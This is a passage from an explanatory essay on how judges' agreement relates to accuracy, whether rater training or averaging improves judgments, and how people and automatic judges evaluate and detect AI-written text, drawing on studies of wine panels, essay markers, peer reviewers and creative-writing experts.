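The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a less flattering account of good taste in *Distinction* (1979). He drew on a survey of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s, in which preferences in music, painting and much else followed class and education. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mostly to highly educated people, while manual workers were much more likely to choose *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that knowing the right works brings social advantages much as money does, and called this knowledge cultural capital. In his view, children from educated families absorb it so early that it looks like a natural gift.

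This seriously challenges Hume, whose true judges need leisure and access to fine works in order to practise and compare. He also assumed that the coarsest painting would impress "a peasant or Indian", and that seeing its faults required knowing superior work.

But the survey results alone can't show which of the two accounts is right. If practice makes people better at telling differences in quality, and wealthier people get more practice, taste will correlate with class even if the skill is real. For example, children who take piano lessons are probably better than other children at hearing real mistakes in a performance, even though access to lessons depends on what their families can afford.

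Evidence that people's opinions of a work change when only its social standing changes would support Bourdieu. For example, educated listeners might drop a piece of music once it became popular. One experiment found evidence of this kind when a false museum credit made art experts appreciate a photograph more. To test Hume's view, researchers could offer free music lessons by lottery to adults from all classes, then play them unlabelled recordings. If they could now detect altered notes or phrasing that others missed, the lessons would have taught them a real skill, which would support Hume. A change in what they liked would be less informative, because they might have learned those preferences from their teachers.

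Both accounts could be partly true of the same person. A concertgoer may hear more in a quartet than her neighbour and also enjoy seeing herself as someone who goes to such concerts.

### Seeing a quality without a rule

Hume needs rules to show that one critic notices more than another. In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), Sibley argued that no set of rules can establish that something is graceful, delicate or garish. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and slender curves, but another vase with both features may be insipid. In his view, people have to perceive such qualities and cannot infer them from a list of other features. A critic can still support her verdict, for example by pointing to a curve, offering a comparison or tracing the line with her hand until the other person sees what she means.

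One page of instructions taught beginners a good part of chick sexing, a skill that experts often couldn't explain, so people can be wrong about whether a skill can be written down as rules. If a written rule let beginners pick out the delicate vases in a new collection as well as critics do, Sibley would be wrong about delicacy. If such rules kept failing on new vases while people who had learned from examples succeeded, that would support him. A computer model that predicted critics' verdicts from measurements of each vase would not refute him, because he accepted that a vase's delicacy depends on its ordinary features. He denied that people could work out whether a vase is delicate by applying a rule to those features.

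Sibley's account makes it harder to expose a bad critic. If a viewer still can't see the grace after the critic has tried to point it out, she may lack the ability, or the grace may not be there. If she does see it, the critic may have only persuaded her that it's there. Agreement among people who looked separately would help to rule out that kind of persuasion, and Sibley, like Hume, ultimately relied on agreement.

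### Can agreement stand in for accuracy?

In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn listed agreement with other experts as a necessary condition for expertise, though he noted that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Weiss and Shanteau, who proposed the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency, argued that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient. Researchers can test whether agreement is at least a useful clue by studying tasks that do have an answer key. Alison Ashton, an accounting researcher (not the Ashton who studied wine judges), did this in 1985 and found that forecasters and auditors who agreed more with others were also more accurate.

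Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, explain why this happens with yes-or-no questions. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their errors are independent, then

chance of agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The table shows how often a better judge and a worse judge would agree with a colleague, depending on how good the colleague is.

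| | Colleague right 70% of the time | Colleague right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge right 80% of the time** | 62% | 44% |
| **Judge right 60% of the time** | 54% | 48% |

The better of two judges will agree more often with a colleague who is usually right, and less often with one who is usually wrong. So agreement with a group identifies the best judges only if its members are right more than half the time on average. If that average is below half, the judges who agree most with the group are the worst ones.

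Kurvers and colleagues used four sets of data to test whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate. Among 40 dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer from images, the rank correlation between agreement with colleagues and accuracy was 0.83. It was 0.84 both for 90 political forecasters and for 99 people who said which of two cities was larger, and 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms. People chosen because they had agreed with others on some cases also did better than average on new ones. Good judges tended to give the same answers, while bad judges made many different mistakes. However, agreement did not indicate accuracy on cases where most people were wrong.

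So agreement is good evidence where people are usually right. A panel that uses agreement to choose its best literary critics assumes that critics are mostly right, which is part of what it wanted to find out.

Listening to the most confident judge doesn't solve this problem. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had answered questions alone and took the more confident person's answer. This beat the better individual when most people were right, but did worse when most people were wrong. People were more confident in the answer that most others gave, whether or not it was true. A dissenter who is right may therefore feel less sure than the colleagues who outvote her. It makes more sense to ask her what she noticed and whether others can check it, as the drinkers could when they emptied the cask.

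### When shared training makes agreement uninformative

Judges who know little about a subject can still agree if they share a rule of thumb. Davis (2000), in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, had auditors estimate how often various errors occur in the accounts of manufacturers, banks and natural resource companies. For manufacturers, agreement was associated with accuracy among all the auditors. For banks, it was associated with accuracy only among auditors with more than three years' experience of banking. Those new to banking seem to have used manufacturers' error rates as an educated guess, so they agreed with each other but were inaccurate.

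Judges also agree more if they rely on similar information. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Broomell and Budescu asked fantasy baseball players to estimate the value of unnamed professionals from a few statistics. Two small groups each saw four statistics about batters. Estimates correlated at 0.88 in the group whose statistics overlapped more in what they measured, and at 0.77 in the other. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference probably came from the statistics and not from the participants' skill.

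If J judges' opinions all correlate with each other at ρ, averaging them helps only as much as averaging a smaller number of uncorrelated judges who are individually just as accurate:

equivalent number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Broomell and Budescu describe 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of advertising pages correlated at 0.60 on average. By this formula, they were equivalent to 13/8.2, or about 1.6, uncorrelated forecasters, and adding more forecasters like them could not have raised the figure above 1.7. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports a similar loss for a panel of AI models. A low figure doesn't prove that the judges are bad, because perfect judges would all give the same answers and 13 of them would count as one.

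A simple model separates agreement that comes from quality from agreement that comes from training. Suppose that each judge's scores correlate at a with true quality and at b with a prejudice that the judges share. If the prejudice is unrelated to quality and the rest of each judge's score is unrelated to anyone else's, then

agreement = a² + b²

The wine judges' average agreement of 0.34 could come from an accuracy of 0.58 with no shared prejudice, or entirely from shared prejudice with an accuracy of zero. Suppose their accuracy (a) is 0.50 and their shared prejudice (b) is 0.30, and they take a course with the trainer who overrates oak. If the course raises b to 0.60, their agreement rises from 0.34 to 0.61, while their accuracy stays at 0.50.

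Comparing people from different schools can help separate these effects. If two trainers have unrelated prejudices, one trainer's students will agree with the other's only as far as both groups respond to quality. In the example, agreement would be 0.61 within each school but only 0.25 between them, and the square root of 0.25 gives the right accuracy of 0.50. The estimate would be too high if the schools shared some prejudices, as two schools in the same wine region probably would, or if the students had compared notes.

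Critics from other centuries and countries could serve as the other school for paintings and books, if they didn't learn their opinions from the same sources. The same question of independence applies to citation counts, which many people treat as a research community's verdict on a paper, because researchers often find papers through other people's citations.

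## Does training raters work, and is it better than adding more of them?

Shared training can make judges agree without making them right. Agreement still matters to an examination board, because a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on who reads her essay. The board can train its markers to apply the same standard or average several markers' scores for each essay, and these methods differ in cost and in the errors they correct.

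### A training session, step by step

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (Raczynski, 2014) describes rater training for a school writing test in the US state of Georgia. Four experts first scored about 175 essays separately, from 1 to 5, on ideas, organisation, style and conventions such as grammar. When at least three of them gave an essay the same score, it became the reference score that trainees should match. The experts left out essays on which they split evenly.

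Trainees first read the essay question and the rubric, the written criteria for each score. They then studied 18 anchor essays for each of the four aspects, which were examples of particular scores with notes explaining them. Next they scored ten practice essays on their own and compared their scores with the experts'. They discussed difficult cases with a trainer, individually or in a group.

Many testing programmes add a qualifying test. Typically, trainees must match the reference score exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays and miss by more than one point on at most two. Once marking begins, supervisors watch for drift, a gradual change in a marker's standard. They may mix essays with known scores into ordinary work, re-mark a sample, or give a short test before each shift. In an earlier Georgia project, Raczynski's markers had each scored at least 480 check essays and matched the experts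 on about 65% of them.

*Teaching raters to see*, a paper on training examiners in the health professions, divides a rater's task into recognising relevant behaviour, interpreting it by the criteria and turning the interpretation into a score. It matches different exercises to these steps. An examiner might fail to notice that a student doctor hasn't washed their hands. She might notice but consider it unimportant, or consider it serious and still give a 4 because she thinks of 4 as a low mark. Only the first error is a problem of discrimination, so a course could correct the other two without teaching her to see anything new.

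### Job appraisal

Most research on rater training concerns managers who score their employees' work. Early courses warned raters about common errors, such as leniency and the halo effect, in which a strong impression of one quality influences the scores for the others. Raczynski describes a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence in which 72 students rated two instructors. Compared with untrained students, those who had received these warnings showed less leniency and halo, but their ratings were further from those of an independent group. A rater who has learned to distrust uniform scores may invent differences even when an instructor deserves high scores for everything.

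Frame-of-reference training instead teaches raters a shared standard through examples, practice and feedback, much as the Georgia course does. In a 1984 experiment by Pulakos, 108 students received this training, warnings about rating errors, both or neither. Those who received only frame-of-reference training gave scores closest to the experts'.

Two reviews combined the results of many such experiments. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four kinds of training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that work with more than four times as many studies. The average benefit of frame-of-reference training was 0.83 standard deviations in the first review and 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud,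 2019). If scores follow a bell curve, a benefit of 0.50 means that the average trained rater does better than about 69% of untrained raters, and a benefit of 0.83 means better than about 80%. The lower figure is probably the better estimate, because it is based on more studies.

These studies usually measure accuracy as agreement with experts' scores, which are themselves judgements. The reviews therefore show that training can bring raters' scores closer to the experts', whether or not the experts are right.

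Roch and colleagues also found that one of the largest gains was in a measure based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores across employees. A correlation isn't affected by how harsh a rater is overall, so raters can improve on this measure while remaining much harsher than the experts. Another large gain was in raters' knowledge of what the employees had done, which suggests that training may also help people notice or remember more.

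Training may help partly by making raters better at recognising poor work. In four experiments, 471 American students received either 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training or a general talk about appraisal. Both groups gave a capable manager similar scores, but the untrained students scored a weak one higher. However, each student rated only two managers, and only the trained students had seen a practice video, so the untrained students had less to compare the weak manager with.

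Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested several kinds of training on 85 psychology students and 42 employees. In both samples, people who took a course combining all the methods came closest to the experts' scores for how well an office worker did their tasks. The student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, so the comparison between courses is uncertain. Participants also became better at recalling what happened in a film each time they took the test, whichever training they had received. The untrained group improved too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the course in observation.

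*Rater training*, a study in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, argues that many earlier experiments had weak control groups. It used a stricter one and found that repeated practice ratings improved results. Some of a course's value may therefore come from practising with the scale, which an organisation could provide more cheaply.

### Essay marking

In 1961 Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton gave 53 readers from several professions no training and asked them to sort 300 student essays into nine grades. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. Examination boards have trained markers since then. The training has made individual markers somewhat more consistent, but it has done less to make them equally severe.

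*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced markers before and after training for an English placement test at a Californian university. Before training, the inexperienced markers were harsher and less consistent. The gap narrowed after training, and most of the 16 became more consistent, but the markers still differed significantly in severity. The study had no untrained group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Eckes cites other studies in which differences in severity remained after training, in one case for three years.

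Suppose four essays have reference scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A marker gives them 3, 1, 4 and 3 before training, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 afterwards. She is still too harsh, but she now puts the essays in the right order, and the board could correct her scores by adding one point to each. Adding the same number to each of her earlier scores would not have corrected them. Training is therefore useful even if it leaves severity unchanged, because a steady difference in severity is fairly easy to adjust for.

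Raczynski warns that such corrections can introduce errors. If a marker who is usually too harsh scores a particular essay correctly, adding a point makes that score wrong. He describes a more cautious approach, in which experts re-mark essays near an important boundary if the original marker's scores look unusual.

Progress during training can also be uneven. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2022) followed 30 new markers through four rounds of a semester-long certification course. Their performance developed in three stages instead of rising steadily, a pattern the paper compares to learning a language. A single test partway through a course could therefore be a misleading guide to how much markers will eventually improve.

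Raczynski tested whether group discussion is worth the expense by randomly assigning 66 markers to train in groups or at their own pace. The 62 who finished then scored 50 new essays. Group training gave no general advantage, although markers trained that way matched the experts slightly more often on conventions, about 75% of the time compared with 71%. The experiment can't show how much either course helped, because everyone received training.

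The markers did worse on essays that divided the experts. For style, those who trained at their own pace matched the reference score about 77% of the time when all four experts agreed, but about 65% when one expert differed by a point. Such disagreement had little effect on scores for conventions, perhaps because grammar leaves less room for reasonable disagreement than style does. The results probably overstate how well the markers would match experts on ordinary essays, since Raczynski left out essays on which the experts split evenly.

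A short course can also work mainly by identifying people who already judge as the examiners do. In another experiment, 48 people recruited online scored 20 practice essays and learned the correct score after each one. They took 32 minutes on average, and only 18 reached the pass mark. Fourteen of those 18 then scored 100 more essays. Their scores typically correlated at 0.77 with the reference scores, compared with 0.88 for experienced markers, whose scores had helped to set the reference.

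This is a good result for half an hour's work, but the experiment doesn't show how much the 14 had learned. Most of them may already have been able to rank essays well, and the feedback may have taught them only where the examiners drew the line between a 3 and a 4. A qualifying test is useful to an examination board either way, but researchers who want to know whether a course teaches anything have to count the people who fail as well.

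### Food panels

Food companies train panels to measure how sweet, sour or bitter a product is, so they can compare recipes. These panels have something close to an answer key, because the trainer can dissolve a known amount of sugar or acid in water. *Basic In-Mouth Attribute Evaluation* (Mihnea, Aleixandre-Tudó and colleagues, 2018) compared such a panel with a group of South African winemakers.

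The panel had 13 people with little experience of evaluating wine, who attended 15 weekly one-hour sessions. They started with solutions of different strengths, such as 0.5 to 6 grams of tartaric acid per litre for sourness. They then tasted wine with the same substances added and discussed how to score it. They struggled to agree about astringency, the drying sensation that tannins cause, so the trainers spent four more sessions on it. The ten winemakers had only a one-hour briefing.

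Both groups then rated 12 red wines from black glasses. The intraclass correlation for astringency was 0.73 within the trained panel and 0.80 among the winemakers, and the groups' overall performance did not differ statistically significantly. The winemakers tended to be better at telling very similar wines apart. Agreement between the groups was 0.61 for astringency but close to zero for the other sensations, probably because the wines were so similar in sweetness, sourness and bitterness.

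The result suggests that fifteen hours of training can bring newcomers close to professionals on a narrow task. But Mihnea and colleagues didn't test a group of untrained newcomers, so they can't show how much of the panel's performance came from the course. The panel also learned to measure sensations rather than judge quality.

### Peer reviewers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a randomised trial with 609 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. One group attended a one-day workshop on what editors want and how to assess clinical trials. Another received similar material to study at home, and a third had no training. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and sent everyone the first paper before the training. Those who reviewed it received the second two or three months after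 the training, and those who also reviewed the second received the third about six months later. The table shows how many of the nine major errors the reviewers found on average after the training.

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Studied at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Attended workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found nearly one more error than untrained reviewers but still missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for earlier performance. Editors rated the reviews from 1 to 5, and home study raised the average on the second paper from 2.56 to 2.85. Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 0.4 would matter to an editor, and this gain was only 0.29. About four fifths of the trained reviewers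 nevertheless expected their reviews to improve.

Training had a larger effect on what reviewers recommended. For the second paper, 92% of those who studied at home recommended rejection, compared with 76% of those without training, and the gap was just as wide for the third paper. But every paper in the trial was bad enough to reject, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time. The training may have helped reviewers to recognise bad papers, or it may only have made them stricter.

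Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviewed ten randomised trials up to April 2022 and concluded that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. Its evidence on finding errors comes from one trial, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures closely match Schroter and colleagues' results for the third paper, so they are probably not independent confirmation. Cochrane estimates the difference at 0.20 to 0.90 errors, which suggests that some of the benefit lasted.

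More personal help does not seem to work much better. In Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, new reviewers for an emergency medicine journal discussed each of their first three reviews with an experienced colleague. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials, including one of mentoring, and found no effect on review quality. Results varied considerably between trials, so some kinds of help may still be useful.

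One apparent success shows how easily a test can exaggerate the benefits of training. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed some of 75 public health professors an 11-minute video about the scale the US National Institutes of Health uses to score research proposals. Those who watched it chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Agreement between reviewers was 0.89 in the group that watched the video and 0.61 in the group that didn't.

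However, the professors only matched four short descriptions, such as "strong but with numerous minor weaknesses", to numbers on the scale, without reading any proposals. The descriptions came word for word from the official definitions. The video had taught the professors what the numbers meant. This was useful because even experienced reviewers had often been wrong, but it wouldn't help two reviewers who disagree about whether a weakness is minor. Cochrane considers this evidence on agreement very uncertain.

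### Why training works better in some fields

Much of the difference between these results comes from whether raters had reference scores in training. When every example has one, a trainer can tell people immediately how far off they were, and they can adjust before the next example. The final test usually measures how closely they match scores from the same source, so it tests the skill they practised. Peer reviewers in the *BMJ* trial had no comparable set of papers with agreed scores to practise on.

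The tasks differed too. A trainee marker may only need to adjust her idea of a 3 slightly, but a reviewer who doesn't understand randomisation can't find an error in it, however clearly an editor explains what reviews should contain. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. People who choose such training may differ in other ways, but it is plausible that reviewers mainly lack knowledge that takes more than a day to learn. Brief training can also improve real accuracy when it teaches a generally useful method, as the hour-long module for political forecasters did.

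Timing also makes the results hard to compare. Experiments on job appraisal often test people straight after training, whereas the *BMJ* reviewers were tested at least two months later. Some of the difference between the fields may therefore be because the reviewers had more time to forget what they had learned.

Reference scores make training easier to test, but the standard behind them may still be wrong. The *BMJ* trial tested whether reviewers could find known errors, so their modest gain is better evidence of accuracy than a large increase in agreement with an expert's opinion.

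### Learning from examples and comparisons

Teachers also want students to judge their own work, which requires more than matching an examiner's scores. Joanna Tai and colleagues (2018) call this evaluative judgement, the ability to make decisions about the quality of one's own work and that of others. They recommend that students practise it by assessing themselves and each other, discussing feedback, and using rubrics and exemplars (samples of work at different levels of quality).

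Students can either score examples of work against a list of criteria or compare them in pairs and choose the better one. Renske Bouwer and colleagues (2018) assigned 20 business students to each method and had them judge essays for half an hour before writing their own. When suggesting improvements, students who had compared pairs commented relatively more on content and structure than those who had used criteria. They also wrote somewhat better essays, but with such small groups the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment suggests that comparison changes what students look at, which is weaker evidence that judgement can be trained than a measured improvement in their judgement would be.

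Examiners can use pairwise comparison for marking as well, under the name of comparative judgement. Each judge sees two essays at a time and chooses the better one, and a computer combines the choices from all the judges into a scale. The usual model says that

chance that essay A beats essay B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the essays' positions on the scale. Essays at the same position each win half the time. An essay one unit higher wins 73% of the time, and one two units higher wins 88%. The computer finds the positions that best fit the judges' choices.

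Comparing work in pairs avoids differences in severity, since a harsh judge and a lenient one must both choose a winner. That makes it attractive for essays, where training often leaves those differences in place, but it can be laborious. San Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 such assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 generally takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work. At 12 comparisons each, 100 essays would require 600 decisions, because every comparison involves two essays. Comparing in pairs also doesn't correct a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer essays.

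### Averaging several judges

Averaging scores from several judges reduces the influence of any one judge's errors. The Spearman-Brown formula, which gave the reliability of average ratings earlier, shows by how much. Suppose two judges' scores typically correlate at r. If each judge's scores have a variance of 1, then r of it comes from a part they share and 1 − r from everything particular to one judge on one occasion. Averaging n judges leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the rest by n. The reliability of the average is the shared part divided by the total:

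reliability of n judges = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average correlation between wine judges was 0.34. For four such judges, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average score a reliability of (4 × 0.34) / (1 + 3 × 0.34), or about 0.67. For ten judges, the reliability is about 0.84. Each extra judge adds less than the one before, and it would take 18 to reach 0.90. The scores of Lawless's six-person wine panels were highly repeatable, which shows that averaging works in practice.

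The same formula can compare training with adding judges. If training raises the correlation between judges from r to s, each trained judge is worth

s(1 − r) / (r(1 − s))

untrained ones. A course that raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.50 would make each judge worth about 1.9 untrained judges, so it would do roughly as much for reliability as doubling the panel. Four trained judges would reach 0.80 instead of 0.67.

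Whether training or adding judges takes less time depends mostly on how much work each judge will do. Suppose training takes as long as marking 50 essays. For a marker who will read 500 essays, training adds 10% to the marking time, whereas having a second marker read every essay would double it. For a juror who will read only 20 short stories, training would take more time than finding another juror. Training also doesn't always help much, and it apparently did little for peer reviewers. Averaging helps whenever judges share some information and their errors are at least partly independent.

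Adding raters can't remove error that comes from variation in the work itself. In a 1987 study, Hunter Breland and colleagues found that a test with two essays had a reliability of 0.59 when one person rated each essay and 0.70 when two people did. If raters had been the only source of error, the second rater would have raised the reliability to 0.74, but students also write better on some days and topics than on others. Extrapolating from the two figures, even an unlimited number of raters would raise the reliability to only about 0.86. Beyond a certain point, adding another essay helps more than adding another rater.

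Averaging markers' scores only partly corrects for differences in severity. If the same panel scores every entry, a harsh marker lowers all the scores equally without changing the ranking. But if different people score different entries, one candidate may get two harsh markers. The organiser can then give each marker many kinds of candidate and adjust the scores for each marker's average severity, or ask markers to compare entries instead of scoring them.

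### Shared biases survive averaging

The formula treats whatever judges' scores have in common as quality. If all judges overrate oaky wines, the formula counts that bias as quality too, and adding more judges won't remove it.

In the earlier example, the trainer who overrates oak strengthened a prejudice the judges shared. His course raised the correlation between judges from 0.34 to 0.61 but left each judge's accuracy at 0.50. The accuracy of a panel's average is the individual accuracy divided by the square root of (r + (1 − r)/n), where r is the correlation between judges and n is the number of judges, so the course made the panel's average less accurate.

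| Judges | Reliability before course | Accuracy before course | Reliability after course | Accuracy after course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

After the course, a panel of ten looks more reliable but is less accurate. Before the course, the judges made different mistakes, and averaging removed many of them. The course replaced some of these with a mistake that every judge makes, which averaging can't remove. The average of four untrained judges would be more accurate than the average of any number of trained ones.

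The numbers are invented, and training people to notice real faults would have the opposite effect. But the example shows why an organiser who plans to average scores should be careful about training that mainly increases agreement. Judges who trained in different places may agree less but produce a better average.

### Should judges talk to each other?

Discussion helps most when somebody knows something that the others can check. If one reviewer notices that a trial's patients were not properly randomised, she can show her colleagues the relevant paragraph, and they should then change their scores. If they had simply averaged their original scores, hers would have counted no more than anyone else's.

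One experiment found that discussion can help with factual questions. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Each group had reached its answer separately, so the groups' mistakes could still cancel out.

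Seeing other people's answers without their reasons can do harm. In an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), 144 students in Zurich repeatedly estimated figures about geography and crime. When they could see each other's estimates, the estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the average did not become more accurate.

Increased agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the discussion helped. In one American funding round described in *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, scientists, patients and other interested people scored proposals and then discussed them, after which their scores moved closer together. Only 13 of the final top 25 proposals had been in the top 25 after an earlier phase. The later phase clearly affected decisions, but much of the change may have come from adding patients and others with different priorities.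 In surveys and focus groups, participants raised concerns about a perceived hierarchy among the reviewers, which would make it easier for one person's view to spread.

In a better test, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2017) had four panels of experienced reviewers discuss the same grant applications. Discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. If the reviewers had mainly uncovered facts about the applications, the panels should have moved towards the same verdicts. Instead, the panels seem to have settled on their own standards, much like students of different wine teachers.

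An organiser can get some of the benefits of discussion without losing the judges' independence. The judges would record their scores before anyone speaks, as Kahneman recommends. The panel would then discuss only the entries it disagreed on, starting with the judge whose score was furthest from the average, who would have to say what she noticed. The others could change their scores if they saw it too. Otherwise, the original average would stand, with her score included.

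## Can people and automatic judges be trained to evaluate AI outputs?

A marker who overrates long essays gives some candidates the wrong grade. Raters of AI output can have a more lasting effect, because developers use their ratings to train models. In a common method, raters choose the better of two answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters favour long answers, the first model will learn to write them, even when the extra length doesn't help.

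Automatic judges now supply many of these ratings. Developers use them to rank models, choose training examples and make development decisions (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, *Who Judges Matters*, 2026). One automatic judge may score every answer that a model learns from, so its biases can have wider effects than those of a wine judge, which affect only the wines she tastes.

### Recognising AI text

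Researchers can know for certain whether a person or a model wrote a text, so they can check whether training makes readers better at telling the difference. Early attempts at quick training achieved little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 online workers read five passages each and judge whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers were right 57.9% of the time with text by GPT-2, a model from 2019, but only 49.9% of the time with text by its successor, GPT-3, which is about what guessing would achieve.

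The researchers then gave 1,170 other people one of three kinds of brief training before showing them GPT-3's text. Some read advice about which features to trust, some practised on three passages and learned the answers, and some practised on three pairs of human and machine text. Practising on single passages helped most, but these readers were still right only 55% of the time. Training had a much larger effect on their confidence and on what they looked at. They called about 65% of their answers definite, compared with 50% among untrained readers, and based their reasons on the content of the text twice as often.

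Feedback after every answer seems to work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each with one by a person and one by the model GPT-4o. A randomly chosen group learned the answer after each pair, and the others learned their results only at the end. The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%. Only the feedback group improved during the session. Every pair was new, so the readers can't have been remembering answers. But all the AI passages came from one model given the same instructions, and the researchers didn't test the readers again later.

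Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without it, people were wrong more often than right when they felt most certain. Many seem to have assumed that a human had written the more readable passage, and the feedback group relied less on this clue.

Some people become good at recognising AI text without formal training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to say whether articles came from American publications or from an AI model. In the first round, the five who often used AI for writing and editing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The other four caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about half of the human articles, yet they were nearly as confident. They tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words the models overused.

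The frequent users got no feedback during the study, but people who write with a model know which text it produced, so their daily work gives them labelled examples, like paintings with the artist's name underneath. Selection may also have played a part, because the study didn't follow anyone from before they started using AI. However, after one frequent user did almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues recruited four more people for their similar experience rather than their scores, and all four did well.

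The skill can be narrow. One of the five caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, then a new model, and none of those that o1-pro had written in a deliberately more human style. Another, who had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human articles for AI writing in the round that included articles by Claude. The five made different mistakes, so their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, which was better than any of them did alone. All the AI articles came from models released in 2024, and newer models' writing may not show the same patterns.

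The experts' skill was also hard to pass on to a machine. Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' clues into a guide and gave it to GPT-4o, but the model still caught only one of the 30 articles in the more human style. The experts, judged by majority vote, caught all 30.

### Experts and ordinary readers on AI prose

Recognising AI text is different from judging how good it is, just as knowing who painted a picture is different from knowing whether the picture is good. A report may obviously be written by a model and still be clear and correct. Readers who recognise AI text may also mark it down just because a model wrote it.

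Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, therefore asked people to compare human and AI prose without telling them which was which. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had a master's degree in creative writing or were studying for one. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words, using 20 samples of each author's work and a description of each excerpt's intended content. Three AI models received the same material. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the books of 30 of these authors.

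The same 28 writers then served as expert judges, though none judged their own work. Three experts and five ordinary readers, from a group of 131, compared each pair of excerpts. The table shows how often the majority preferred the human excerpt.

| | Experts: quality | Ordinary readers: quality | Experts: closeness to the author's style | Ordinary readers: closeness to the author's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
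| **Against models with samples only** | 82.7% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| **Against the fine-tuned model** | 37.8% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Experts strongly preferred human writing until the model was fine-tuned on the authors' books, and then they usually preferred the AI's. Ordinary readers had no clear preference at first but also favoured the fine-tuned model. The comparison with the fine-tuned model was somewhat unequal, because it had trained on whole books while the writers had only 20 samples. It also can't show which would write the better novel, since a short excerpt doesn't test plot or structure.

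The experts agreed with each other on quality much more than the ordinary readers did (kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22). The experts also gave longer reasons and referred more often to particular images, sentences and choices of viewpoint. Ordinary readers mostly praised clarity and flow. One complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing very long ones.

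The experts' higher agreement may come partly from preferences they learned in similar American programmes, and the study can't separate the effect of teaching from that of selection.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to tell AI writing from human writing. The experts may have disliked these as faults in the writing, or only as signs of a machine, in which case they were partly judging authorship rather than quality. Researchers could test which is true by putting the same clichés into excerpts that readers know were written by people.

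Several of the 21 writers interviewed afterwards lost confidence in their own judgement when they learned that they had preferred AI writing. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and missed what was more distinctive. That worry is a good reason for a judge to reconsider, but learning who wrote a text isn't enough by itself. The words are the same, so their quality is too, unless the judge also values something about how the text came to exist, as people do with original paintings.

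Researchers can create a partial answer key for writing by damaging it on purpose, much as the *BMJ* trial inserted errors into medical papers. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) made three damaged versions of each of 326 short stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences, or having a program translate the story into German and back ten times. They asked eight models for feedback and told the models to say so if a story was perfect.

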